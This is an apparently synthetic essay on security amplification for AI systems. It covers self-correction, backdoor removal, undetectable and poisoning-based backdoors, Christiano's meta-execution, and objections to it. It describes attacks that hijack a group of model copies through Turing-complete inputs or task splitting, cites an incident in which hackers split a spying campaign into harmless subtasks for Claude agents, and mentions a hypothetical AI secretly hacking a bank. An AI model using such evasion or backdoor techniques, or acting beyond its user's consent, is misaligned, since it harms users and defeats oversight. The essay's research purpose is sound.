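Suppose a program P is meant to compute f(x) = 7x mod 101, the remainder after dividing 7x by 101. Its inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 100. P gives the right answer on 96 of them and always gives a wrong answer on the other five, one of which is 40. An attacker who knows this can submit 40, and a vote among copies of P will fail no matter how many copies there are.

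In 1990 the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a way to get reliable answers from such a program. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains that they paired a test of whether a program is good enough to correct with a method for correcting it. The method uses the fact that f is linear, so f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any r. Rearranging gives:

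f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

One way to find f(40) is to pick r at random from 0 to 100, run one copy of P on 40 + r and another on r, and subtract the second answer from the first. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 100. If r is 25, the copies receive 65 and 25, and neither receives 40. P should return 51 for 65 and 74 for 25, and 51 − 74 is −23, which is 78 modulo 101. This is the right answer, since 7 × 40 is 280, which leaves a remainder of 78 when divided by 101.

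The result can be wrong only if P fails on r or on 40 + r. Each of these inputs is equally likely to be any of the 101 possible values, so P fails on each with probability 5/101. The chance of at least one failure is therefore at most 10/101, or about 9.9%. If the group repeats the process with a fresh r each time, the results are independent, and a majority vote makes failure rarer.

| How the group answers x = 40 | Runs of P | Chance of a wrong answer |
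|---|---|---|
| One copy, asked directly | 1 | 100% |
| Majority of three copies, asked directly | 3 | 100% |
| One self-corrected answer | 2 | at most 9.9% |
| Majority of three self-corrected answers | 6 | at most 2.7% |
| Majority of eleven self-corrected answers | 22 | at most 0.03% |

The copies are identical and deterministic, so they share every flaw. The vote still works because the attacker chooses the question but not the numbers the copies receive.

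The same limits hold for every x, so no choice of input lets an attacker exceed them. If users can accept a failure rate of 5%, the group with three self-corrected answers has no bad inputs, and an attacker can't find one even with P's code and unlimited computing power. An attacker who keeps resending one question needs at least 108 attempts for a 95% chance of a wrong answer with three votes, and more than 10,000 with eleven.

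P on its own resembles System B, which always failed on a few inputs and never on the rest. Self-correction makes the failures random. No input now fails more than 9.9% of the time, but some inputs that P always got right fail occasionally. Voting can then reduce these chance failures, which is the purpose Christiano gave to reliability amplification.

The attacker must not know r in advance. Someone who knew that r would be 25 could submit 15, and one of the copies would receive 40. The part of the system that picks r, subtracts and counts the votes must also work correctly.

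This works even if nobody knows that 40 is a bad input, or that P has any bad inputs. Christiano likewise wanted security amplification to fix flaws that nobody had identified. This is only an analogy, because Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld were correcting programs for numerical problems, not AI systems that answer questions. But it shows that a group of copies can be less vulnerable than one copy even when they share every weakness.

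### Functions that allow self-correction

This trick is an example of a random self-reduction, a way to compute the answer for one chosen input from the answers for inputs that are each uniformly random. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, define it with two ingredients. Query functions turn x and some randomness r into new inputs u₁, …, u_k, and a recovery function p combines the answers:

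f(x) = p(x, r, f(u₁), …, f(u_k))

Each new input must be uniformly random on its own, whatever x is, but the inputs can be related to each other. In the example, someone who sees only 40 + r or only r learns nothing about the number 40, but someone who sees both can subtract to find it. Erata and colleagues note that a weak device can therefore also use two powerful ones without revealing its question, provided those two do not communicate.

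Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced random self-reducibility in the 1980s to show that if breaking an encryption scheme is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average. A self-corrector uses the same connection in the other direction, turning a program that is right on most inputs into one that is very probably right on any input. According to *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024), every function with a random self-reduction has such a corrector.

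Polynomials have one too. For a quadratic function f modulo 101:

f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r)

Each of the three new inputs is uniformly random. In general, a polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 queries, as long as the modulus is a prime large enough for the degree. A higher degree also requires a more accurate program, because any of the extra queries can return a wrong answer. If P is wrong on a share ε of inputs, a self-corrected answer is wrong with probability at most (d + 1)ε. This bound must be below one half to guarantee that voting helps, so P must be wrong on fewer than a quarter of inputs for a linear function and fewer than a sixth for a quadratic.

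For forty years, experts found these reductions by hand. Erata and colleagues built a tool that evaluates a function at related random points, searches for equations that fit the results, and checks the equations algebraically. It found reductions for 43 of 80 mathematical functions with a fixed set of query types, and for 64 when a language model could propose new types. These included the first known reduction for the sigmoid, a function that many neural networks use to keep a signal between 0 and 1. But a reduction for one sigmoid does not give a reduction for a network that combines millions of them.

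### Removing backdoors without detecting them

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to trained models that may contain a backdoor, a flaw hidden there on purpose. In one example, a tax agency buys a model that flags suspicious tax returns. Every copy of the model has a backdoor that the developer secretly built in, which makes it approve a fraudulent return when the filer slightly changes how they write their address.

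Looking for the backdoor may not help either. In 2022, Goldwasser and three other researchers showed that a developer can hide some backdoors so well that nobody can feasibly tell the model from a clean one, even with access to its weights, without breaking a standard cryptographic assumption. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) puts their strongest construction into code for a fairly simple type of model.

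Other backdoors are easier to uncover. An attacker who can only mislabel training examples must rely on ordinary training to teach the model which inputs trigger the backdoor. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can then learn the same rule by repeating the training. The defender needs the model's weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used, including examples of the trigger. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no working backdoor of this type that the defender could not uncover. But a defender may have no examples of the trigger, and a dishonest developer can write a backdoor directly into the weights.

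Goldwasser and colleagues compare their alternative to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their defense makes two assumptions. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the buyer can easily check on random examples. The correct answers must also lie close to a function with a particular kind of structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The buyer must know the kind of structure in advance, and the attacker must not be able to change it. The defense assumes nothing else about the model, so the attacker can place the model's errors anywhere.

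For linear functions, a buyer cannot reuse P(x + r) − P(r), because the inputs are now lists of n ordinary numbers within a bounded region, and they do not wrap around. Adding r to x could produce an input outside the region, where the model may never have worked. Even if x + r stayed inside the region, its distribution would depend on x, which the attacker chooses.

Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a straight line with x, so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly random within the region. The correct answers rise or fall at a constant rate along the line, so the researchers can estimate the answer at x from the model's answers at the two points. They repeat this with new points and take the median of the estimates, which a few bad answers cannot change much.

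The guarantee covers every x, including one the attacker chose to trigger the backdoor. With very high probability, the result is within a chosen distance δ of a clean reference function's answer. The method needs no new training data, and the number of times it has to run the model does not depend on n. Training a linear model from scratch would take a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to n.

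### What the guarantee costs

The suspect model has to be extremely accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose n is 100 and x lies at the center of a ball of radius 1. In so many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the two random points might be at distances of 0.98 and 0.99 from x. Predicting the answer at x from two points so close together magnifies any error. If the model's answer at one point is off by 0.001, the prediction is off by about 0.1.

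The basic method for linear functions guarantees an answer within δ only if the model is within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For n = 100, the model must be 2,000 times more accurate than the final answer. For quadratic functions with the same n, the proof requires it to be about four billion times more accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable in a closely related setting. An attacker can also move the final answer anywhere within the permitted error. If the noise in the true data is harmless and the buyer has some trusted examples, an improved method for linear functions magnifies errors less and removes any consistent bias.

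They also describe a method for models whose inputs are a series of yes-or-no facts. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of simple patterns, each of which depends only on whether an even or odd number of certain facts are true. If the correct function gives every pattern either a large weight or none, then any model that is accurate enough on average must give substantial weight to the patterns with large weights, wherever the attacker put its errors. The method runs the model to find these patterns, then estimates their weights from trusted examples. This produces an entire clean model over which the attacker has almost no influence. The method works for small decision trees, which classify an input using a short series of yes-or-no questions about it.

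The structure matters in both methods because it connects the answer at x to the answers elsewhere. If a separate coin flip determined the correct answer for each input, knowing the answers to a million other inputs would not help you find the answer to x. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for such functions, querying a suspect model is essentially no better than collecting random examples and training a new one.

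*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem related to security amplification, which Christiano had proposed earlier. The defender can read the model's full description and has to decide whether a particular input triggers a backdoor. The attacker has to make the backdoor work for a trigger chosen at random, because planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger.

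A defender with unlimited computing power can use a form of voting. The defender repeatedly takes a small random sample of the model's answers, uses each sample to predict the answer to the suspicious input, and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the model's answer. This works if the backdoor changes so few answers that most samples include none of them, and if the possible functions are simple enough to predict from small samples.

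Defenders with realistic computing power can do less. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense works for all circuits of reasonable size, a class that covers practically any computation a computer can finish quickly. Some narrower classes are easier to defend, such as decision trees with uniformly random inputs, where checking for a backdoor takes only as long as running the tree once.

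This proof rules out a universal defense against backdoors, but it does not show that security amplification must fail. It relies on an attacker who rewrites the model and scrambles its code to hide the change. Weaknesses that a model learns from people, or picks up by accident in training, may be much easier to work around.

### Why open-ended questions are harder

A group of AI copies might use self-correction for a calculation with the right structure. This is worthwhile only if running the unreliable program several times takes less work than computing the answer another way. It isn't worthwhile for 7x mod 101, for example, because any calculator can compute that directly.

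Nobody has found a random self-reduction for open-ended questions in ordinary language. Suppose the question is whether an argument for sabotaging a project is sound. A reduction would have to replace that question with others, each of which could equally well have come from any other argument, and use the answers to determine whether the original argument is sound. Adding a random number to 40 hides it completely, and subtracting undoes the change exactly. Adding random letters to an argument produces nonsense, and no known operation uses answers about nonsense to judge the argument. Rewording the argument keeps it readable but also keeps the idea that may persuade every copy.

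The copies would also have to answer most of the random questions correctly, and someone would have to be able to check that they did. Random strings of letters rarely form a question with a right answer. A developer could instead draw from the questions people normally ask, but the disguised questions would then have to look like a random selection of those, whatever the attacker had written.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real models. They leave open whether real-world data often has the broader kinds of structure that allow this defense. A developer who cannot disguise a whole argument can still choose how much of it each copy reads, but every piece will contain something the attacker wrote.

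## Splitting the input so that no copy sees the attack

Christiano's main answer to the independence objection is to make sure that no copy sees the dangerous input. A clever argument for sabotage would persuade ten copies of him only if all ten read it. If the group can deal with the argument in small pieces, and no piece is dangerous by itself, the copies can share every weakness and still be safe.

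Defenses that delete random words from a message also show each voter only part of it, but each voter must judge the message alone from a few scattered words. In Christiano's method, the copies pass their results to one another, so the group can use the whole message even though no copy reads all of it.

### How meta-execution handles a sentence

The method, meta-execution, stores everything as messages (short texts that can contain pointers to other messages or to other copies). A copy might see "Is [1] larger than [2]?" without seeing what either pointer leads to. It can open a pointer, ask another copy a question, or send back an answer. It can also include a pointer in a question without opening it.

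Christiano's example was the agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Suppose an attacker sends the sentence "Alice is not playing solitaire." The first copy sees only a message like "the string with the list of characters [x]", and has other copies divide the string into words. The next message is "the sentence with the list of words [x]". Each word is now behind a pointer to a copy that has read that one word and can answer questions about it. From their answers, the group builds up the meaning in layers:

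- [a] has the property [b].
- [b] is the property of not having the property [c].
- [c] is the property of currently doing [d].

One copy has read "not" and another has read "solitaire", but no copy has seen all three words together. The group can still answer questions about the sentence.

This deals with the phrase in the input, but the copies also write messages, and one of them might write the phrase by accident. Christiano made the problem harder by supposing that the agent fails if it even thinks of the phrase. An agent that saw the letters one at a time might get as far as "not playing so", guess how the phrase ends, and fail.

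Christiano's answer was for the copies to vary their wording at random. They don't know which phrase is dangerous, but they can treat the input with suspicion and word their messages so that whoever sent it has little control over the exact sentences they produce. If a copy picks at random from a thousand equally good ways to word a message, and only one contains the phrase, an attack that used to work every time now works one time in a thousand. To do better, the attacker has to create a situation in which the group will probably write the phrase despite the random wording, which Christiano thought was quite a bit harder.

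The remaining failures happen by chance, so reliability amplification can reduce them. Long computations would need that reduction, because if the same risk comes up a thousand times, the phrase has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once.

Splitting the input works only against unusual phrases. Christiano thought an agent that fails on "one more" was probably beyond help, since the copies would write those words all the time. Reading a thousand-word message one word at a time would also be very slow, though repeated rounds should help. One group might split sentences into words. A model distilled from that group should then handle whole sentences more safely, so the next group would only have to split the message into sentences.

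### The complexity argument

In 2018 Christiano set out a more general argument, which needs a measure of how complex a question is. He imagined picking a question at random by any method that isn't actively malicious. He might type random characters, or ask about something that had happened to him. Half the time, he would first draw another random question and then pick one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is:

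k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit means a question is half as likely. A question that comes up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits.

Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy, and k_0 the complexity at which questions become too simple to split. The argument then runs as follows:

1. One copy is safe on every question simpler than k_A, because k_A is where attacks begin.
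2. Suppose k_0 is below k_A. Then the questions that nobody can split are all safe.
3. Suppose also that the copies can split any question above k_0 into strictly simpler ones.
4. An input of complexity k_A could break one copy. But the group's copies receive it only as pieces simpler than k_A, which are safe.
5. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than k_A. The group can now take the place of the single copy, and the process can start again.

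Suppose the simplest attack on one copy has a complexity of 60 bits, and splitting an input makes each piece at least 5 bits simpler than the whole. Any input below 65 bits then reaches the copies as pieces below 60 bits, so the simplest attack on the group is at least 65 bits. After another round, it is at least 70 bits. With each 5-bit increase, someone drawing questions at random would need 32 times as many draws to find the attack, which is the kind of multiplication Christiano wanted from each round.

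Attackers don't have to choose their inputs at random, though, so the argument holds for every attacker only after enough rounds to make the simplest attack too complex for anyone to produce. The argument also assumes that a group of well-behaved copies behaves well as a whole, even if an attacker targets the way the group combines the pieces.

### Why each piece has to leave something out

The third step requires every subquestion to be simpler than the question it came from. Christiano's example is the subquestion "When did [a] happen?", which could come up in answering "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" or "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" Each parent question gives the random process another way to reach the subquestion, which makes the subquestion more likely and therefore simpler.

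Suppose each question has N subquestions. To reach the subquestion Q′ through a particular parent, the process has to choose to draw a subquestion at all (probability ½), draw that parent, and then pick Q′ out of the N possibilities (probability 1/N). Adding this up over all the parents Q_i gives:

µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Q_i) / 2N

The sign is "greater than" because the process can also reach Q′ in other ways. Q′ is therefore simpler than its parent Q whenever Q accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the parents' total probability. With N = 16 subquestions, that share is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so someone who sees only the subquestion must have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing its parent. This means each subquestion must omit about 5 bits of information about its parent.

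| Equally likely parents, with N = 16 | Probability of the subquestion, relative to one parent | Complexity, relative to one parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1/32 | up to 5 bits higher |
| 32 | at least the same | no higher |
| 64 | at least 2 times | at least 1 bit lower |
| 1,024 | at least 32 times | at least 5 bits lower |

"When did [a] happen?" easily meets the condition, because thousands of questions could lead to it. A subquestion that quotes an attacker's whole argument is likely to come from only one question, so this calculation gives no reason to think the subquestion is simpler than the original. The condition also has to hold for every question above k_0, including questions that an attacker designs to violate it.

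Choosing the wording at random makes the condition easier to meet. Christiano extended the definition to cover a copy that picks its question at random, with probability η(Q) for each question Q. The complexity of η is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all Q. A single question with µ = 10⁻⁹ has a complexity of about 30 bits. If a copy instead picks evenly among a thousand such questions, the ratio is 10⁻³/10⁻⁹, or one million, and the complexity falls to about 20 bits.

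This definition also limits how often the copy can ask a question that is an attack. With a ratio of one million, no question can be more than a million times as likely to come from the copy as from µ. So if attacks make up one in 10⁸ draws from µ, they make up at most 1% of the copy's questions, and a vote can handle a 1% failure rate.

Christiano wrote that there was "no way" his measure µ was the right definition, and that he expected to do better. He thought one important ingredient would be a way of splitting questions so that any small set of subquestions comes from a much larger set of parent questions. An attacker then couldn't rely on a small set of strange questions that produce only one another.

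### Are the smallest questions safe?

The argument fails at the start if even the simplest questions can be attacks. Christiano suggested checking this by brute force, with the overseer being a thoughtful researcher who knows about all the familiar dangers. One person writing a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. He suspected that if they put some effort into making the questions dangerous, they would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as they would by drawing questions at random. Testing their 2 million questions would then be equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random ones.

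He therefore thought it would be easy to test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He felt "pretty safe" relying on that many to contain none and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and he didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. No test could cover 10³⁰ questions, because even at 2 billion a year it would take about 5 × 10²⁰ years.

These limits allow very little text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ possible two-word phrases, and the number of possible phrases passes 10³⁰ between seven and eight words. Ordinary questions can be somewhat longer for the same complexity because their words are more predictable than randomly chosen ones.

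Finding no attacks would also be only limited evidence of security. If 10⁸ random draws turn up no attack, developers can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 3 in 10⁸ of all draws. But the search would miss a particular attack with a probability of exactly one in 10⁸ 37% of the time. The result would also apply only to the overseer that was tested. Each round of distillation can give the copies new weaknesses, so developers would have to repeat the search on every new model, though models at least answer much faster than people.

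Some small questions may be dangerous because a person can answer them in twenty seconds without being able to say anything about where the answer came from. Most such intuitions may be sound, but a few may be wildly unreliable, and an attacker could make the whole decision depend on one of those. Christiano called this an appeal to a broken intuition. He gave the example of someone who considers a thought experiment about simulations and torture, panics, and gives an irrational answer.

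He suggested several ways to limit the damage. The group could ask about many random variants of the question, in case the trouble comes from one wording. It could examine the question abstractly for signs that intuition is unreliable there, or compare the answers to a range of similar questions. It could also treat the reaction as only one piece of evidence about the question. If a thought experiment makes a copy conclude that some action is extraordinarily important, that is a reason to take the action seriously, but not an overwhelming one.

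Asking about variants is a form of voting, so it helps only if most of the variants get a sound answer. Christiano added that if an intuition survives all these checks, it isn't clear why anyone should call it a vulnerability. But an intuition can be consistent and still be wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, and most people still see them as unequal however the drawing varies. People discovered the mistake by measuring the lines, but many questions about what to do can't be checked by anything like measurement.

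### Arguments that stay convincing

Splitting a message into words doesn't help if its reasoning is what makes it dangerous. Another of Christiano's examples was an "unreasonably compelling" argument, one that persuades a copy without giving it a good reason. He expected his starting agent to cope with arguments made by people, but was more worried about arguments from something much more intelligent, which might be able to convince the agent of almost anything.

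At some point the group has to decide whether the argument is sound. To do this without reading the argument, a copy would have to answer a question like "Does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" while leaving most of what is behind the pointers unopened. If it opened everything and consulted its intuition, it would be reading the argument. Christiano believed that people can find procedures that are at least slightly more abstract than this, and more accurate than intuition. He regarded this as largely an empirical question that people could investigate without powerful AI.

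He also needed a standard for when a copy has been wrongly persuaded. He proposed that an evaluation is mistaken if the person, once they fully understood how it was done, would no longer think they should have been persuaded. So a second copy can review a record of the first copy's reasoning, which lists steps such as "I concluded that [x] followed from [a] and [b]". If the second copy also finds the record convincing and the argument is still bad, then either one of the steps is wrong, in which case another round can split that step further, or the record as a whole is misleading the reviewer.

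The second possibility could repeat without end. An attacker might find an argument that convinces the first copy and leads it to write reasoning that looks sound to the second, whose review then looks sound to a third, and so on. Christiano called this a kind of fixed point. If one exists, the effort needed to find it is an upper limit on the group's security, however many rounds of amplification follow.

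He found it very hard to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that such an argument would be a problem. If it kept convincing people no matter how carefully they examined their own reasoning, perhaps they were right to be convinced.

That seems too generous, because all the reviewers are copies of the same AI. Suppose every copy trusts confident experts too much. A confident expert makes a bad argument, and the first copy accepts it. The second copy sees in the record that the first gave weight to the expert's confidence, and thinks this was sensible. The independence objection applies here as well, since the copies share their standards for judging reasoning.

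Christiano thought a different failure was much more likely. Groups might be unable to evaluate arguments in this indirect way, so the copies would have to read them. Splitting the input would then not protect them from the arguments he was worried about.

### What a group can still do with small pieces

Dai raised translation as a problem for splitting the input. A bilingual person has learned from a huge number of examples how French sentences correspond to English ones, but can use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and seeing what comes to mind. If each copy sees only one or two words, none of them can use that knowledge.

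Christiano accepted this and proposed splitting the tasks anyway. The group's translations would get worse, and after enough rounds it might not know French at all and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. In effect, he was replacing the original human overseer with an "impoverished" one who can answer only the billion most common questions, and whose answers could all be written in a table. The proposal depends on whether a group that consults such a table often enough can become arbitrarily intelligent.

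He hoped the group could make up for its lost abilities by learning from the outside world, including human experts. These outside sources may be harmful, which brings back some of the danger, but he thought this approach would at least separate that danger from the problem of training the AI. He thought that if amplification worked at all, there was about a 50% chance it would rely on a small set of reasoning skills that people understand explicitly. Otherwise it would use a messier set learned from people.

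In a later discussion with Dai, Christiano was more hopeful about translation itself. Copies could work out what a sentence means, then express that meaning in the other language. To find the meaning, they would cut the sentence in two at each possible place, list plausible meanings for both halves, and ask which combinations make sense. Dai pointed out that this requires a lot of linguistics. Machine-learning systems had learned to translate, but as far as he knew, they had not learned to do so by applying linguistics, so splitting the task might replace a skill that models can learn with one they can't. Christiano agreed that this is a general restriction on iterated amplification.

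Christiano had some informal evidence that perception can be split. In a game inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, two debaters argue about what an image shows. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and defend that by saying that two lines meet at an angle of 60 degrees at the edge of the left ear. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. Christiano played three rounds and believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. Three rounds are weak evidence, but they show how a claim about a whole picture can depend on pieces that are each too small to mislead anyone.

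Dai's deeper worry was that corrigibility might be like translation. Being helpful depends on knowledge that people can't fully put into words, such as a sense that a request is ambiguous or that someone would object to a particular way of carrying it out. Dai expected a group limited to small pieces to be too literal and to misread requests without realising it. The group could try to learn better from people outside it, but an attack might corrupt them if they saw large pieces of text, and they couldn't use what they knew if they saw only small ones.

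Christiano replied that he was using the word more narrowly. In one of Dai's examples, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would think this wrong. Christiano called that a failure of competence, which can happen even when an AI is sincerely trying to help, and he thought a capable AI would probably avoid it. He wanted a starting set of skills that never leads the group to work against its user, and that makes the group more competent as it grows. Dai accepted that he had misunderstood. Christiano called the criticism a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

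The complexity argument works only if the pieces can be small enough to keep attacks out and still large enough for the copies to use what they know and do useful work. Neither Christiano nor Dai showed that such a size exists.

### Little testing and little discussion

Christiano later added a note to his original proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He gave no reason there. A likely one is that a group which splits everything loses some human abilities, such as those used in translation. He had conceded that this would happen and that the group would have to recover the lost abilities by other means, for example by learning from outside sources.

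He had also proposed two experiments in which people would play the part of the copies. One would test whether people can judge arguments in the abstract at least as well as they can directly. The other would test security by choosing a simple idea and checking whether the group could make decisions without any member encountering it, even when someone chose the inputs to expose a member to it. Before publishing the proposal, he had spent part of a summer trying out meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. The project left him significantly more optimistic about his claims, but unsure whether the method was a practical way to automate programming in the short term.

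Later research on split tasks has mostly measured whether the answers are right. Ought, a research organisation, planned experiments on how much a group of people can achieve when each sees only a small part of a problem. No attacker chose the inputs in Christiano and colleagues' 2018 toy problems or in the 2025 million-step experiment.

A direct test of security would not be hard to design. Researchers could train a model to fail on a secret phrase, build a group from copies of it, and let an adaptive attacker who knows the phrase optimize inputs against the whole group. They could then compare the effort needed to break the group with the effort needed to break one copy, and see whether a second round of splitting multiplies that effort again. A phrase would be the easiest case, and repeating the experiment with a persuasive argument would show whether the copies can judge reasoning that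 they haven't read.

The idea may lack tests partly because few people still work on it. One contributor to the forum thread *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* wrote that most people care more about whether an algorithm works in the real world, while the contributor preferred to ask whether there is any case in which it goes badly. Security researchers have to ask the second question, because an attacker will look for that case.

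In a comment on Christiano's original proposal, another reader asked why hardly anyone discussed security amplification or meta-execution any more. The reader had searched the forum and found only one passing reference in three years, and wondered whether people no longer thought the problem was important or had found it too hard. The only reply was that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

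## Why safe pieces may not make a safe group

Suppose a company lets its AI approve any payment of up to $1,000. An attacker submits one request for ten payments of $900 to the same account, and the group gives each payment to a different copy to check. All ten copies approve, and each is right about the payment it was given. The group still pays out $9,000, because no copy was asked to add up the total.

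The complexity argument for splitting the input assumes that attackers can't exploit the way a group combines its pieces.

### An input that works like a program

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety was doomed. Dai won half the money for the argument about learning corrigibility in small pieces. Eric Langlois won another $3,000 for arguing in a comment that meta-execution makes individual copies harder to corrupt but leaves the system as a whole quite vulnerable.

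Langlois's argument uses the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules that determines what the head does next. With the right table, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A system that can imitate every Turing machine is called Turing complete.

Langlois thought meta-execution was Turing complete, because one pointer could lead to the contents of the tape and another to the position of the head. Suppose an attacker hides a table of rules and a tape in what looks like an ordinary task. The copies might then receive questions like these:

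- What symbol is at position [h] of [t]?
- Which rule in [r] applies to the symbol [a] in the state [s]?
- What does [t] become if the symbol at position [h] changes to [b]?

Every question is harmless, and the copies can answer all of them correctly. But the attacker wrote the rules and so controls what the group computes.

Langlois compared this to return-oriented programming, a way of attacking ordinary software. Many computers block instructions that an outsider has placed in memory, so the attacker uses instructions the program already contains. A bug lets the attacker overwrite the addresses that determine which instructions run next, so that each one points to a short fragment of the program's own code. The fragments run one after another and together carry out the attacker's computation, even though the program's code is unchanged.

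Langlois suspected that any group able to answer general questions would be Turing complete, because it is very easy to build a Turing-complete system by accident. One of his examples was a processor instruction that only moves data, yet is enough for any computation. The essay *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* likewise argues that Turing completeness will almost inevitably appear in any reasonably complex system unless someone actively prevents it.

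This shows how much an attacker could do with control of the group, but not that an attacker can get control. Web browsers run programs written by strangers and are usually safe because they limit what those programs can do. A group could similarly run the attacker's machine and report its output without acting on it. Return-oriented programming needs a bug that lets the attacker choose what runs next. The equivalent in a group would be text that determines which questions the copies ask one another. Such text is hard to rule out because the questions have to depend on the input somehow. Christiano called the argument an "intuition pump" for why security amplification is probably harder than it seems, and it doesn't support much more than that.

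William Saunders contributed another point to Langlois's comment. If developers have to accept that the group can run any program, they can only hope that malicious inputs are hard to find or rarely work. But the less each copy sees, the harder it may be for the group to notice and avoid such an input. Smaller pieces could therefore make each copy more secure but the group less secure.

Suppose one copy reading a whole message would recognise an attack 90% of the time. If 50 copies each read a fragment instead, each with an independent 1% chance of noticing something wrong, the group would notice only about 40% of the time. Attackers have already hidden their aims by splitting up tasks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that had Anthropic's model Claude break a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which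 other Claude agents then carried out.

A group could let one copy read the whole input but allow it only to raise an alarm. An attack that fooled this copy could stop it from raising the alarm but could not make it do anything else. An attacker would still design the input to fool the copy so that the attack went undetected.

### Good people operating a machine

In his 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued more generally that aligned parts do not necessarily form an aligned whole. He adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. The room produces sensible answers in Chinese, though the person inside understands none of them. If the room orders dinner in Chinese, the person's taste in food has no effect on the order.

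The same can happen when every member of the group means well. Yudkowsky imagined training many kind and moral people to operate the parts of a Turing machine. Their morality would not carry over to whatever the machine computed. Letting them write a different symbol when they saw fit wouldn't help, because none of them could tell whether the computation was being used for good or evil. Christiano had described groups in which people work for one day and pass questions along without anyone seeing the whole picture, which Yudkowsky called a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

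He wanted to know what narrower assumption Christiano was relying on, since aligned parts don't always make an aligned whole. He didn't conclude that such a group could never be aligned.

Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on that claim. He thought misalignment results from specific optimization pressures. He planned to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat.

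Christiano's reply is reasonable for a group that nobody is attacking. A bureaucracy of decent clerks may give poor answers, but it is unlikely to produce a clever plan against its own users unless something pushes it towards one. An attacker does this from outside. In Langlois's scenario, the harmful optimization comes from the person who wrote the table of rules, not from the copies. Christiano's reply therefore depends on the group being secure against such inputs, so it can't be used to show that the group is secure.

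### Mistakes in dividing the work

Dai and Christiano returned to the subject in 2019, discussing the risk that reinforcement learning would exploit flaws in the overseer. Christiano suggested that developers might reduce this risk, for example by keeping the new model close to one that imitates the overseer, but he thought they would have to fix the flaws anyway. Searching through many possible actions for the one with the highest rating is effective, and he thought an AI would need to do it to compete. Iterated amplification also involves optimization, because it amplifies whatever optimization its members do.

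Dai thought a search run by the overseer would probably be safer than the search in reinforcement learning. The overseer knows the situation and can decide how many actions to consider, or avoid generating the kinds of actions most likely to trigger a flaw. In training, developers must choose the safety rules in advance and apply them to every situation.

Christiano said he mostly hoped to solve the problem with security amplification. Dai had already taken that into account, but he worried that meta-execution might add flaws of its own, because breaking a task into subtasks is like programming, and people make mistakes when they program. He connected this with Christiano's concession that security amplification removes only the weaknesses that came from the human.

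The payment system at the start of this section has this kind of flaw. A developer who noticed the flaw could add a subquestion about the total, but an attacker might notice it first.

A vote may not help, because identical copies tend to divide the same task in the same way. If three groups all fail to check the total, all three approve the payments. A participant in *Prize for probable problems* suggested having copies solve a problem in several different ways, then either taking a majority vote or treating disagreement as a sign of danger. If nine out of ten ways of dividing the task leave out the total, a majority vote approves the payments, but a rule that stops at any disagreement blocks them.

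### How one bad answer becomes many

In practice, some copies will fail, either by chance or because a dangerous piece gets through. Other copies will then read the failed copies' answers. FAR.AI warned that the failure could spread through a whole tree of questions, and Christiano's prize announcement listed errors that grow through amplification among the obstacles that might make his approach unworkable.

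A simple model shows when errors grow. Copies at level 0 answer the smallest questions, and every copy at a higher level reads the answers of b copies one level below. Let f_d be the probability that a copy at level d fails. Suppose a bad answer corrupts its reader with probability q, and that copies above level 0 fail in no other way. Each answer then corrupts its reader with probability q·f_{d−1}. The reader is safe only if none of the b answers corrupts it. If these events are independent:

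f_d = 1 − (1 − q·f_{d−1})^b

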